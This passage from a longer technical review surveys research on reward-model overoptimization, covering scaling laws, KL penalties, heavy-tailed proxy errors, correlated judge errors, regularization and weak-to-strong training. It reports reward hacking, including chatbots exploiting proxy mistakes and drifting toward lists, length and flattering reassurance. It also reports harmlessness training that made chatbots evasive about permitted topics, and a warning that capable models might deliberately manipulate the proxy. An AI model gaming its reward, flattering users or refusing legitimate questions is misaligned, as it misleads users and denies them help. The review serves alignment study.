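The coefficient α reflects how quickly the answers improve early on, and β reflects how strongly the curve bends downward. In best-of-n sampling, both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size. With both methods, β fell as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

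Gao and colleagues also explain why β matters most for unfamiliar cases. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of every gain in proxy reward would be real, and more search would never make the answers worse. For example, if the gold reward had a variance of 3 and the noise a variance of 1, three quarters of each gain would be real. The fall in gold reward must therefore have another cause. They attribute it mostly to answers moving outside the range on which the proxy was accurate, so they interpret the decline in β as a sign that larger proxies are more robust off-distribution.

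In one of the paper's examples, a proxy with only 12 million weights scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge". The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about a tornado being a swirling cloud of swirling air. From the first answer to the second, the proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

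### Larger proxies postpone the fall

In an invented example of how the coefficients matter, a small proxy has α = 1.0 and β = 0.25, and a large one has α = 1.2 and β = 0.20. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). The number of samples n needed to reach a distance d satisfies log n − (n − 1)/n = d². Since (n − 1)/n is close to 1, n is roughly e^(d² + 1).

| | Small proxy | Large proxy |
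|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2 | 3 |
| Samples at the peak | about 147 | about 22,000 |
| Gold reward with 147 samples | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Gold reward with 22,000 samples | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| Samples at which all the gain is lost | about 24 million | about 10^16 |

The large proxy does better at every amount of search in the table, but it has most of its advantage by 147 samples. Increasing to 22,000 takes about 150 times as much sampling and adds only 0.2. A developer who has only the proxy reward can't see either peak, because the proxy reward is still rising when the gold reward starts to fall.

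In reinforcement learning, gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a small change in β can move the peak a long way. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the maximum gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79. These distances aren't comparable with the ones in the table, because reinforcement learning covers far more KL distance than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement.

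As long as β is above zero, both formulas have a peak, so a larger proxy delays overoptimization but doesn't prevent it. If β kept falling with the logarithm of the proxy's size, it would eventually reach zero, but the trend isn't reliable that far beyond 3 billion weights.

Gao and colleagues compared a language model with 1.2 billion weights and one with 6 billion. The larger one started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but the gold reward of both peaked at almost the same KL distance, so the larger model did not seem to exploit the proxy's mistakes sooner. They tested only these two sizes, and they warn that the laws may break down once language models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Today's chatbots are far more capable than either model, so this part of the result probably applies to them least well.

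### How much search the data can support

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones usually improved faster. Larger proxies didn't need much less data to reach the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results contradicted this. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Chance corresponds to a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.655 after one pass through 8,000.

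The figure of 2,000 probably depends on what the reward model has to learn. Clymer and colleagues' reward models learned some narrow distinctions almost perfectly from at most 650 examples. A proxy that has to learn everything a gold model rewards, across all kinds of instructions, has a harder task.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever mix of model size and data had produced that loss. They found weak evidence for this. If it is true, capacity affects robustness only through validation loss, and a small proxy trained on more data is as safe as a large one with the same loss trained on less.

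Two proxies with equal loss can still make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights, changing only the random seed. They then made five reward models from each copy. Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on familiar comparisons. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, in both summarization and chat and at all three sizes. Reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen answers much lower than the model that had chosen them, and this gap did not disappear in the larger models. The proxies could still be equally robust on average, but their validation loss doesn't show which answers each one overrates.

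Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance that the developer allows, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve. The best of m answers is then, on average, at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.0 for 100 answers and 4.3 for 10,000. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers and, in this simplified setting, gives no information about the others. Once the search has found the best answers that can be identified from the data, searching further can't help.

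Gao's formulas describe how the gold reward changes as a developer keeps optimizing against a given proxy, including the fall. The newer law describes the most that a developer could gain by choosing the amount of search well, so it levels off instead of falling. Its limit comes from the data, and the law doesn't include the size of the proxy.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the law with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward from best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers. A straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this reward at all three sizes. When they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the line still explained about 95% to 96% for the two smaller proxies. A straight line in log M fit nearly as well,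 and for the smallest proxy there was not enough evidence to tell which fit better.

These fits test the shape of the curve, not how much a larger proxy gains. The experiment added data by increasing the number of questions from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per question. Some of the benefit of more data may therefore come from variety, as it did when Delphi learned from acts in context.

According to the theory, the allowed KL distance should grow like log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1%, the formula taken at face value allows a distance of about 8, or about 8,000 samples, with 300,000 comparisons, and a distance of about 3.4, or about 80 samples, with 3,000. An unusual moral dilemma that has little in common with the training cases has a low p, so the theory suggests that it leaves less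 room for search even when the dataset is large.

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the optimized answers and retrain the proxy. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k such rounds adds βd log k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to three would therefore add as much reward as going from three to nine. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimization always remained.

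### What a KL penalty can and can't do

The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty, λ times the KL distance, from the proxy reward. This regularizes the language model but doesn't change the value model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like early stopping, in that training ended nearer to the original model but the gold reward at any given KL distance was the same as without the penalty. The proxy reward at that distance was higher, so the gap between the two rewards was wider. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

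*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows why a weak penalty is dangerous. Ideal penalized training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the proxy overrates an answer by one point, the answer's probability is multiplied by an extra e^(1/λ) before rescaling, which is 2.7 when λ is 1 and 55 when λ is 0.25. The loss from using a proxy in place of the gold reward can therefore grow exponentially as the proxy's errors get larger or the penalty gets weaker.

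Rare, extreme errors can make even a strong penalty ineffective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into true value plus error. If the error is independent of true value and light-tailed (huge errors are extremely rare, as on a bell curve), relaxing the penalty can raise true value without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed (huge errors are less rare), a language model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying close to the original model, without giving better answers.

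Suppose the original model gives a certain absurd answer one time in a billion, and the value model scores that answer a million points too high. If a new language model gives the answer one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the original, its average score is about 1,000 points higher, but its KL distance from the original is only about 0.013.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion weights, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched directly for text that the larger model overrated. Giving the best text they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL distance of over 13. These results are reassuring about extreme errors, but the favorable theorem also requires errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably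 are not. A value model that overrates kind-sounding answers makes most of its errors on a recognizable type of answer, so the language model can learn to produce that type during training.

### Small models and length

Direct preference optimization and related methods train the language model on the comparisons without a separate proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that these methods overoptimize too. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones.

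As the models moved further from their starting points, the share of comparisons they won rose and then fell. With weaker penalties, most runs of the largest model did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, though a quadratic in d, the form he found for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well.

The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, and under the same penalty it moved much further from its starting point than the others. The largest was less prone to overoptimization, and with one method it showed little or none in the range tested. Size made a clear difference, but in these methods the value model and the language model are the same network, so a larger one is also better at generating text.

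Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the models' scores came from answer length alone. Length explained considerably more for the 1-billion-weight model than for the two larger ones, and more at every size when a stronger KL penalty kept the model closer to its starting point. They suggest that limiting a model's capacity, through either its size or a tight KL limit, makes it extrapolate more from simple features. This agrees with the falling length bias in *WorldPM*, and is evidence against the hope that restricting a model will make it rely on the intended reason.

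Correcting for the length bias changed the trade-off between quality and KL distance, but the models still overoptimized. A model's accuracy in ranking the training comparisons was a poor predictor of the quality of its summaries. In one method, accuracy and quality rose together, but only because larger models did better on both. There was no visible relationship among models of the same size.

### When the gold standard is wrong too

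Gao's experiment measures how well a proxy tracks another reward model, but moral judgment requires tracking what people actually intend. Gao and colleagues name this gap as the main limitation of their work. Labels can differ from what people intend, and because the experiment defines the gold model as correct, it can't measure that difference.

In the sponge riddle, for example, the proxy chose from 30,000 answers and picked one about a pothole, "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model, which is the experiment's standard for judging answers, scored this answer higher than "A sponge", 0.55 to 0.48.

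The same thing could happen with the gambler who asks whether he has to tell his wife. In this invented example, the proxy and the gold model both score reassurance too highly, and the last column shows what raters would say on reflection.

| Reply | Proxy | Gold | Raters on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her tonight | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| You are a loving husband, so wait | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
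| The same, with five more lines of praise | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

Optimization moves the chatbot from the first reply to the second and then to the third. The experiment would count the move to the second reply as progress and only the move to the third as overoptimization, although the first move did all the moral damage. A larger proxy that copied the gold model more exactly would stop at the second reply, so the experiment would count it as more robust.

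Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated optimized answers with both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies and PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen this data. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning, which is evidence that an evaluator can miss errors when it is trained on the same data as the proxies.

Researchers also tried averaging the scores of five reward models so that one model's mistake would count for less. This helped, especially when the five came from different pretraining runs, but it failed when all of them made the same mistake. In one experiment on helpfulness, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training comparisons. After reinforcement learning against the averaged score, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists.

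Using a more capable model as the gold standard may not solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to pick the better of two answers and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. On a general test, three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five smaller open models. On comparisons about safety, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.29. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. So do models with the same developer or architecture, and Gao's gold model and proxies were all built on GPT-3.

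On the general test, the errors of a leading model and a small one had a correlation of only 0.07. A strong gold model should therefore catch most of a small proxy's mistakes but miss more of a large proxy's. Part of the apparent benefit of size could come from larger proxies sharing more of the gold model's errors. The size of this effect is unknown, because Hossain and colleagues studied prompted judges rather than trained reward models, and some of the shared errors on safety may be cases where the official label is debatable.

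Human judges can expose such errors if they are instructed to look for the right thing. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained chatbots against preference models for harmlessness. Too much training made some replies overly harsh and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to others. One chatbot, asked whether white people are superior to other races, firmly said no and then told the user they were "valued and worthy exactly as you are".

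Another group of chatbots, trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness, became evasive. The people who judged harmlessness had picked the less harmful answer, and few answers are less harmful than a refusal to discuss the subject. For the final tests, the researchers told raters to prefer thoughtful answers over evasive ones when both were harmless. By this standard, the chatbots' harmlessness ratings fell late in training. The researchers suspect that the preference model had been rewarding evasiveness all along, which it had probably learned to do from the earlier judgments.

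## What regularization and restricted training change

Developers hope that a small value model will learn simple rules, but a large one has more knowledge. To try to get both, a developer can train a large model under constraints. Some constraints push the model toward simpler rules. Others keep it close to the language model it was built from, which preserves concepts such as betrayal and consent along with everything else that model learned in pretraining.

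### What each constraint holds fixed

Weight decay adds a penalty of (β/2) × ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and β sets the penalty's strength. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), which adds a scoring head to a chatbot, points out that this penalty assumes weights centered on zero. The paper uses "prior regularization" instead, which limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

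Weight decay can weaken abilities that a network learned in pretraining. Suppose recognizing betrayal depends on a weight that pretraining set to 2, and no training comparison involves betrayal. Weight decay slowly shrinks the weight toward 0, while a penalty on distance from the starting weights leaves it at 2. In low-rank adaptation, the trainable weights are only a correction to the frozen pretrained weights, so shrinking them moves the model back toward its pretrained state.

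| Constraint | What it limits | What it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay on all weights | The size of the weights | Simpler rules, possibly at the expense of pretrained concepts |
| Early stopping | The number of updates | Rules that the model learns quickly |
| Low-rank adaptation | The directions in which the weights can change | Adjustments to pretrained concepts |
| Head-only training | Every layer below the last | A weighted sum of features the model already has |
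| Hidden-state penalty | Drift in the hidden representation | Pretrained concepts, with some room to adapt |
| Output penalty | The scores | Moderate or consistent scores, whatever the rule |
| Ensemble | No individual model | Verdicts that several models share |

The two aims overlap. A model that stays close to its pretrained state also learns a rule that has a short description given that state, but the same rule might need a very long description for a model starting from scratch. Ensembles are the exception. Averaging several models cancels only the errors they don't share, which is why the averaged reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues still led a chatbot to write too many lists.

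### Nearly the same network, different generalization

The way a model turns its hidden representation into a score can matter as much as a penalty. Razin and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model that use the same language model, data and loss. An explicit reward model has a linear head:

r = u · h(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the hidden representation of question x with answer y, and u holds the head's weights. An implicit reward model, the kind that direct preference optimization produces, uses probabilities:

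r = β × log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the probability that the trained language model gives the answer, π₀ is the probability from the original one, and β is now a fixed scale.

To see why the two generalize differently, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ changes the score of some other answer. They simplified the problem by keeping the hidden representations fixed. For the explicit model, the change is proportional to

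h(other) · [h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)].

The other answer's score rises if its representation is more like the preferred answer's, even if the two answers share no words.

For the implicit model, the change also depends on the exact words. Suppose raters prefer "Return it" to "Keep it" when the shopper asks about her £20. Training makes "Return" a more probable opening, and others become less probable because the probabilities of all possible openings must add up to 1. "Give", as in "Give it back", is also a natural opening, so it is among the most likely to lose probability. Training can therefore lower the score of an answer that means the same as the preferred one.

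In the extreme case of one-word answers, Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model never exceeds 50% accuracy on words missing from its training data. An explicit model can rank such words correctly if their hidden representations fall on the right side of its learned boundary.

The researchers then trained the explicit and implicit models on a simple task, which was to rank four handwritten answers that agree with a statement above four that disagree. Both kinds ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%. The implicit models had learned the original wording so thoroughly that they nearly always ranked disagreement above agreement.

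The results on ordinary preference data are less one-sided. The table averages six language models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | More of the same | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | More of the same | 97.1% | 97.2% |
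| Mathematics | Mathematics with differently worded answers | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

A linear head helps with new wording but not with new subjects. After training on chat, the implicit models scored 10 points higher on mathematics and code than the models with a linear head, and Razin and colleagues do not settle why. Training on mathematics did not help either kind of model judge chat or code.

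They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Implicit models recognized valid cycles with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than explicit models, even though they could not produce any.

In an earlier comparison, Lin and colleagues found a more uniform advantage for explicit models. They trained models with 2 and 7 billion weights on one preference dataset and tested them on others. The two kinds did about equally well on familiar comparisons, where the explicit model was ahead in 52% of experiments, but it was ahead in 95% on unfamiliar ones. The implicit models' accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most. Explicit models did better when either the questions or the answers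 changed. However, the new questions were still requests for summaries, which is a smaller change than going from chat to code.

The two kinds of model have almost the same number of weights, so parameter count can't explain these gaps. The findings suggest that giving a moral value model a linear head makes its verdict on the nurse's lie less likely to depend on how the advice is phrased. They give no reason to expect a linear head to help with dilemmas that have a new structure.

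### Penalties on scores and hidden states

The Bradley-Terry loss keeps rewarding a wider gap between two scores, however wide it already is. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked at where in the network the widening happens. A score from a linear head is a product of three factors:

r = ‖u‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ,

where ‖u‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the head's weights and of the hidden representation, and ψ is the angle between them. The length of the head stayed close to 1 throughout training, so the gap had to widen through the hidden representations, whose lengths became more and more spread out.

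This can make a model confident for no good reason. If two answers both have a cos ψ of 0.5 but their representations have lengths of 4 and 10, their scores are 2 and 5. The model then predicts that 95% of raters would pick the second answer, even though both representations make the same angle with the head's weight vector. Hong and colleagues found that the typical lengths shifted on unfamiliar answers, and they consider the spread in lengths a main cause of overoptimization.

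Their remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization. A batch is the group of comparisons that a model processes in one training step. The new loss is

Bradley-Terry loss + λ × (average of all scores in the batch)².

The spread in lengths shrank, though the exact mechanism is unclear. They explain this as a penalty on extreme scores, but that doesn't quite follow from the formula. A batch with scores of 10 and −10 averages 0 and incurs no penalty. If the average is too high, the penalty pushes every score down by the same amount. It discourages scoring all the answers to some questions much higher than all the answers to others, which the Bradley-Terry loss allows because it compares answers only within a question.

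To test the penalty, they trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons labeled by an existing reward model, which served as the gold standard. They then tested the trained models on new questions answered by four chatbots absent from the training data. The table shows Kendall's τ, the share of answer pairs that the model and the gold standard rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

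| Base model | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 0.507 | 0.521 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.587 | 0.611 |

The penalty helped the larger models more, and in both families the larger model without it beat the smaller model with it. Tests of two other losses partly support the diagnosis. A loss that widens the gaps even further made every model worse. However, a loss that normalizes the scores so that their size no longer counts also made every model worse, which suggests that the size carries some useful information.

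Hong and colleagues then applied the penalty to a Llama model with 8 billion weights and compared it with a published reward model trained on the same data. The strongest penalty raised accuracy from 47.8% to 55.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favors the worse answer, but lowered it from 88.4% to 81.9% on the easy part. Overall accuracy stayed at 70%, and safety accuracy stayed at 96%. The penalty made the model rely less on style without making it better at judging content.

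That trade can still be worthwhile once a chatbot is trained against the model, because optimization would exploit the model's preference for style. A chatbot trained against a moderately penalized model wrote answers 39% shorter than one trained against the unpenalized model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the other chatbot.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) constrains the hidden representation more directly. The reward model keeps training to generate text while it learns to score answers, so its representation must stay useful for predicting words. This limits how much training on comparisons can change that representation.

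Regularization can also penalize inconsistency. *reWordBench* (2025) trains a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. The model also became more robust to changes very unlike paraphrasing, but its robustness did not improve on safety comparisons. The suggested reason is that the training data, HelpSteer2, has no explicit safety cases. If so, a value model that learns to ignore wording in disputes about money and chores may still score a case about a medical secret differently when it is reworded.

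*DynaCF*, by Liu and colleagues, constrains training more loosely by giving less weight to comparisons whose scores depend on style, and here the smaller model gained more. It caught up with the larger model trained without reweighting on hard cases and matched it on the safety part of RewardBench 2 (79.4% against 78.9%), but remained behind on RM-Bench safety (88.7% against 90.2%). With the same reweighting, the larger model stayed ahead on both safety tests, with 81.8% and 91.3%.

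When Liu and colleagues set the weights before training and never updated them, the smaller model's accuracy on hard cases fell to 38.5%, worse than with no treatment. They explain that a model's shortcuts form during training, so a check made beforehand picks out the wrong comparisons.

### Small teachers and large students

In weak-to-strong training, a small model learns from the original judgments and labels new cases, and a large model then learns from those labels. Burns and colleagues studied this method in 2023 as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In such experiments the large model often outperforms the small one, but usually on cases much like the training data.

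Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether the improvement holds on other datasets. They used three collections of comparisons about harmlessness (Anthropic's, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL) and three about helpfulness. For each collection, they trained a teacher, either a Llama model with 1 billion weights or a Qwen model with 1.7 billion, on half of the data. The teacher then labeled the other half for a student with 8 billion weights from the same family. If the teacher gave an answer a 70% chance of being better, the student learned to predict 70%. The researchers tested the teacher and the student on all three collections of the same kind.

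They suspected that students lose useful pretrained concepts as they fit the teacher's labels, so they added an anchoring loss. It requires a frozen copy of the student from before training. For each token t (a word or part of one) in an answer, the loss compares the d numbers in the student's last layer, h(t), with those in the copy, h₀(t):

D = average over the answer's tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² / d.

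The student minimizes its usual loss plus λ × D for both answers, with λ set to 0.0001. It can still change its representation, but only if the change lowers the usual loss by more than it raises the penalty.

Le and colleagues measure success with three differences in accuracy:

- Source gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the dataset they trained on.
- Transfer gain is the same difference on a dataset that neither has seen.
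- Net transfer is the transfer gain minus any loss on the training dataset.

The last of these exposes some false successes. In SEAM, an existing method, the large model writes reasons that the small one uses to choose labels. One run produced a student that was 9.95 points better than its teacher on unseen data but 15.67 points worse on the training dataset, for a net transfer of −5.72.

An older measure calculates how much of the gap between the teacher and a large model trained on the original labels the student closes. This percentage becomes misleading when the gap is tiny. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the gap for Qwen was 0.08 points and the anchored student gained 2.21 points, so it closed about 2,700% of the gap.

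### Which model loses more when the dataset changes

Le and colleagues also trained large models on the original labels, so their results include a direct comparison of model sizes. The table averages their accuracy figures over the two families. Each dataset counts equally in the "same" and "other" columns, so differences in difficulty between datasets cancel out.

| Model and labels | Harmlessness, same dataset | Harmlessness, other datasets | Helpfulness, same dataset | Helpfulness, other datasets |
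|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, original labels | 82.4% | 79.6% | 73.7% | 63.3% |
| Large, original labels | 84.3% | 82.3% | 76.2% | 67.8% |
| Large, small model's labels | 84.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| Large, small model's labels, anchored | 84.7% | 81.6% | 76.0% | 68.0% |

With original labels, the large model scored higher in 17 of the 18 harmlessness comparisons and tied in the other. Its average lead was 1.9 points on the dataset it had trained on and 2.7 points on the others. For helpfulness, its leads were 2.5 and 4.5 points, and it lost one of 18 comparisons. The small models started lower and also fell further on unfamiliar cases, which contradicts the standard argument for small models that they fall less.

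The comparison is limited because it tests models on pairs of chatbot answers rather than moral dilemmas. Its largest models also have 8 billion weights, and the reversal on harmlessness in *WorldPM* appeared in larger ones. The three harmlessness datasets may also share a shortcut, because the preferred answer was the longer one in only 34% to 43% of their comparisons. A model that had learned to favor short answers would therefore do better than chance on all three.

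The choice of training dataset could matter more than model size. The small Llama model scored 85.9% on PKU-SafeRLHF's test after training on that dataset, but 93.6% after training on RAIL. The 8-billion-parameter model scored only 89.3% after training on PKU-SafeRLHF.

Large models also outperformed small ones when trained only on the small models' labels. On unfamiliar harmlessness data, they scored 1.7 points higher on average. The labels included the small models' mistakes, but the large models could use better concepts to generalize from the labels.

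Anchoring added about 1.5 points on unfamiliar helpfulness data but only 0.3 on unfamiliar harmlessness data, where it made no real difference to the Qwen models. Le and colleagues calculate that, over all the tests, an anchored student fell 5.45 points short of a large model trained on the target dataset itself. Most of that gap, 5.22 points, came from training on comparisons from a different dataset, since it remained even when the student's dataset had its original labels. The other 0.23 came from having a small teacher.

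### Mild constraints and severe ones

Le and colleagues compared anchoring with other ways of restricting a student trained on the HelpSteer3 helpfulness dataset. The entries show how many points the student gained or lost relative to the small teacher, first on HelpSteer3 and then on two datasets that neither model had seen, Anthropic's and UltraFeedback.

| Constraint on the student | Llama | Qwen |
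|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adaptation, rank 16 | 1.7, 1.5, 4.8 | −3.1, 0.0, 0.2 |
| The same, stopped early | 2.5, 3.8, 6.3 | −3.8, −3.2, −0.6 |
| Rank 8 instead of 16 | 1.5, 2.9, 6.1 | −3.7, −3.7, −3.3 |
| Penalty on distance from the starting weights | 2.7, 4.2, 9.0 | not tested |
| Anchoring | 3.6, 8.2, 7.9 | 0.3, −2.6, 4.7 |

Early stopping and a lower rank helped the Llama student on unfamiliar data but hurt the Qwen student. Even with anchoring, the Qwen student did worse than its teacher on Anthropic's data at every strength tested. A large Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also did worse on Anthropic's data than the small one. The two datasets' raters seem to value different things, and preserving a model's pretrained concepts doesn't give it information about which of those concepts the new raters care about.

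Anchoring the student more strongly to its pretrained state generally made it perform worse, and the best student was not the one that stayed closest to that state. In the Llama experiment, multiplying λ by 100 lowered the student's score by 1.0 point on the training dataset and 2.9 points on Anthropic's data.

A much harsher restriction eliminated the advantage of size. Le and colleagues scaled back everything that finished students had learned to a quarter of its strength. On the datasets they had trained on, these students scored 22 to 31 points below their small teachers, with the worst result on the RAIL harmlessness data. Scaling back a finished model isn't the same as training it under a strong constraint, since its parts have learned to work together at full strength. But the result shows that a large model that stays too close to its pretrained state can make much worse judgments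 than a small one that has learned the task.

A large value model under a mild constraint is usually better than a small one, at least for models with 1 to 8 billion weights. But most of this advantage comes from the large model's pretraining, since the large model usually does better even without an added penalty. The constraint strength at which the advantage disappears depends on the model family and the data.

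### When a constraint locks in a shortcut

A small calculation shows how regularization can favor a shortcut. Suppose a value model's hidden representation is frozen, and it has one feature for how supportive an answer sounds and another for how honest it is. The base model represents supportiveness more strongly. In the training comparisons, the better answer is 3 units higher on supportiveness and 1 unit higher on honesty. Training has to find weights s and t that separate the two scores by at least 1, while a penalty keeps s² + t² as small as possible:

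3s + t ≥ 1.

The solution with the smallest penalty is s = 0.3 and t = 0.1, so supportiveness supplies 0.9 of the gap and honesty only 0.1. When the gambler asks whether he has to tell his wife, the reassuring answer is 3 units more supportive and 1 unit less honest, so it scores 0.8 higher. If the base model had represented honesty more strongly than supportiveness, with the 3 and the 1 swapped, the same penalty would have produced the right verdict. Doubling both numbers, as a larger model with clearer versions of both concepts might, would not change the result.

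A counterexample can correct this, but only if the penalty is weak enough. Suppose the gambler's case joins the training data, with the honest answer labeled as better. The weights must then also satisfy

−3s + t ≥ 1,

and the cheapest solution becomes s = 0 and t = 1. The model now judges by honesty alone, but s² + t² has risen from 0.1 to 1. Under a strong penalty, it is cheaper to get the gambler's case wrong and keep relying on tone. With more counterexamples or a weaker penalty, switching to honesty pays off.

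Real models show signs of the same problem. Rafailov and colleagues' models relied more on length when trained with a strong KL penalty. The reward models trained to preserve their base models' features also kept much of the difference in values they had inherited. Such regularization preserves unwanted preferences along with useful concepts.

A constraint is therefore safest when the training data already contain cases that separate the reason from the shortcut, and when training gives those cases enough weight. The image classifiers that did best on rare groups of birds were heavily regularized, but their training also used labels that identified the rare groups.
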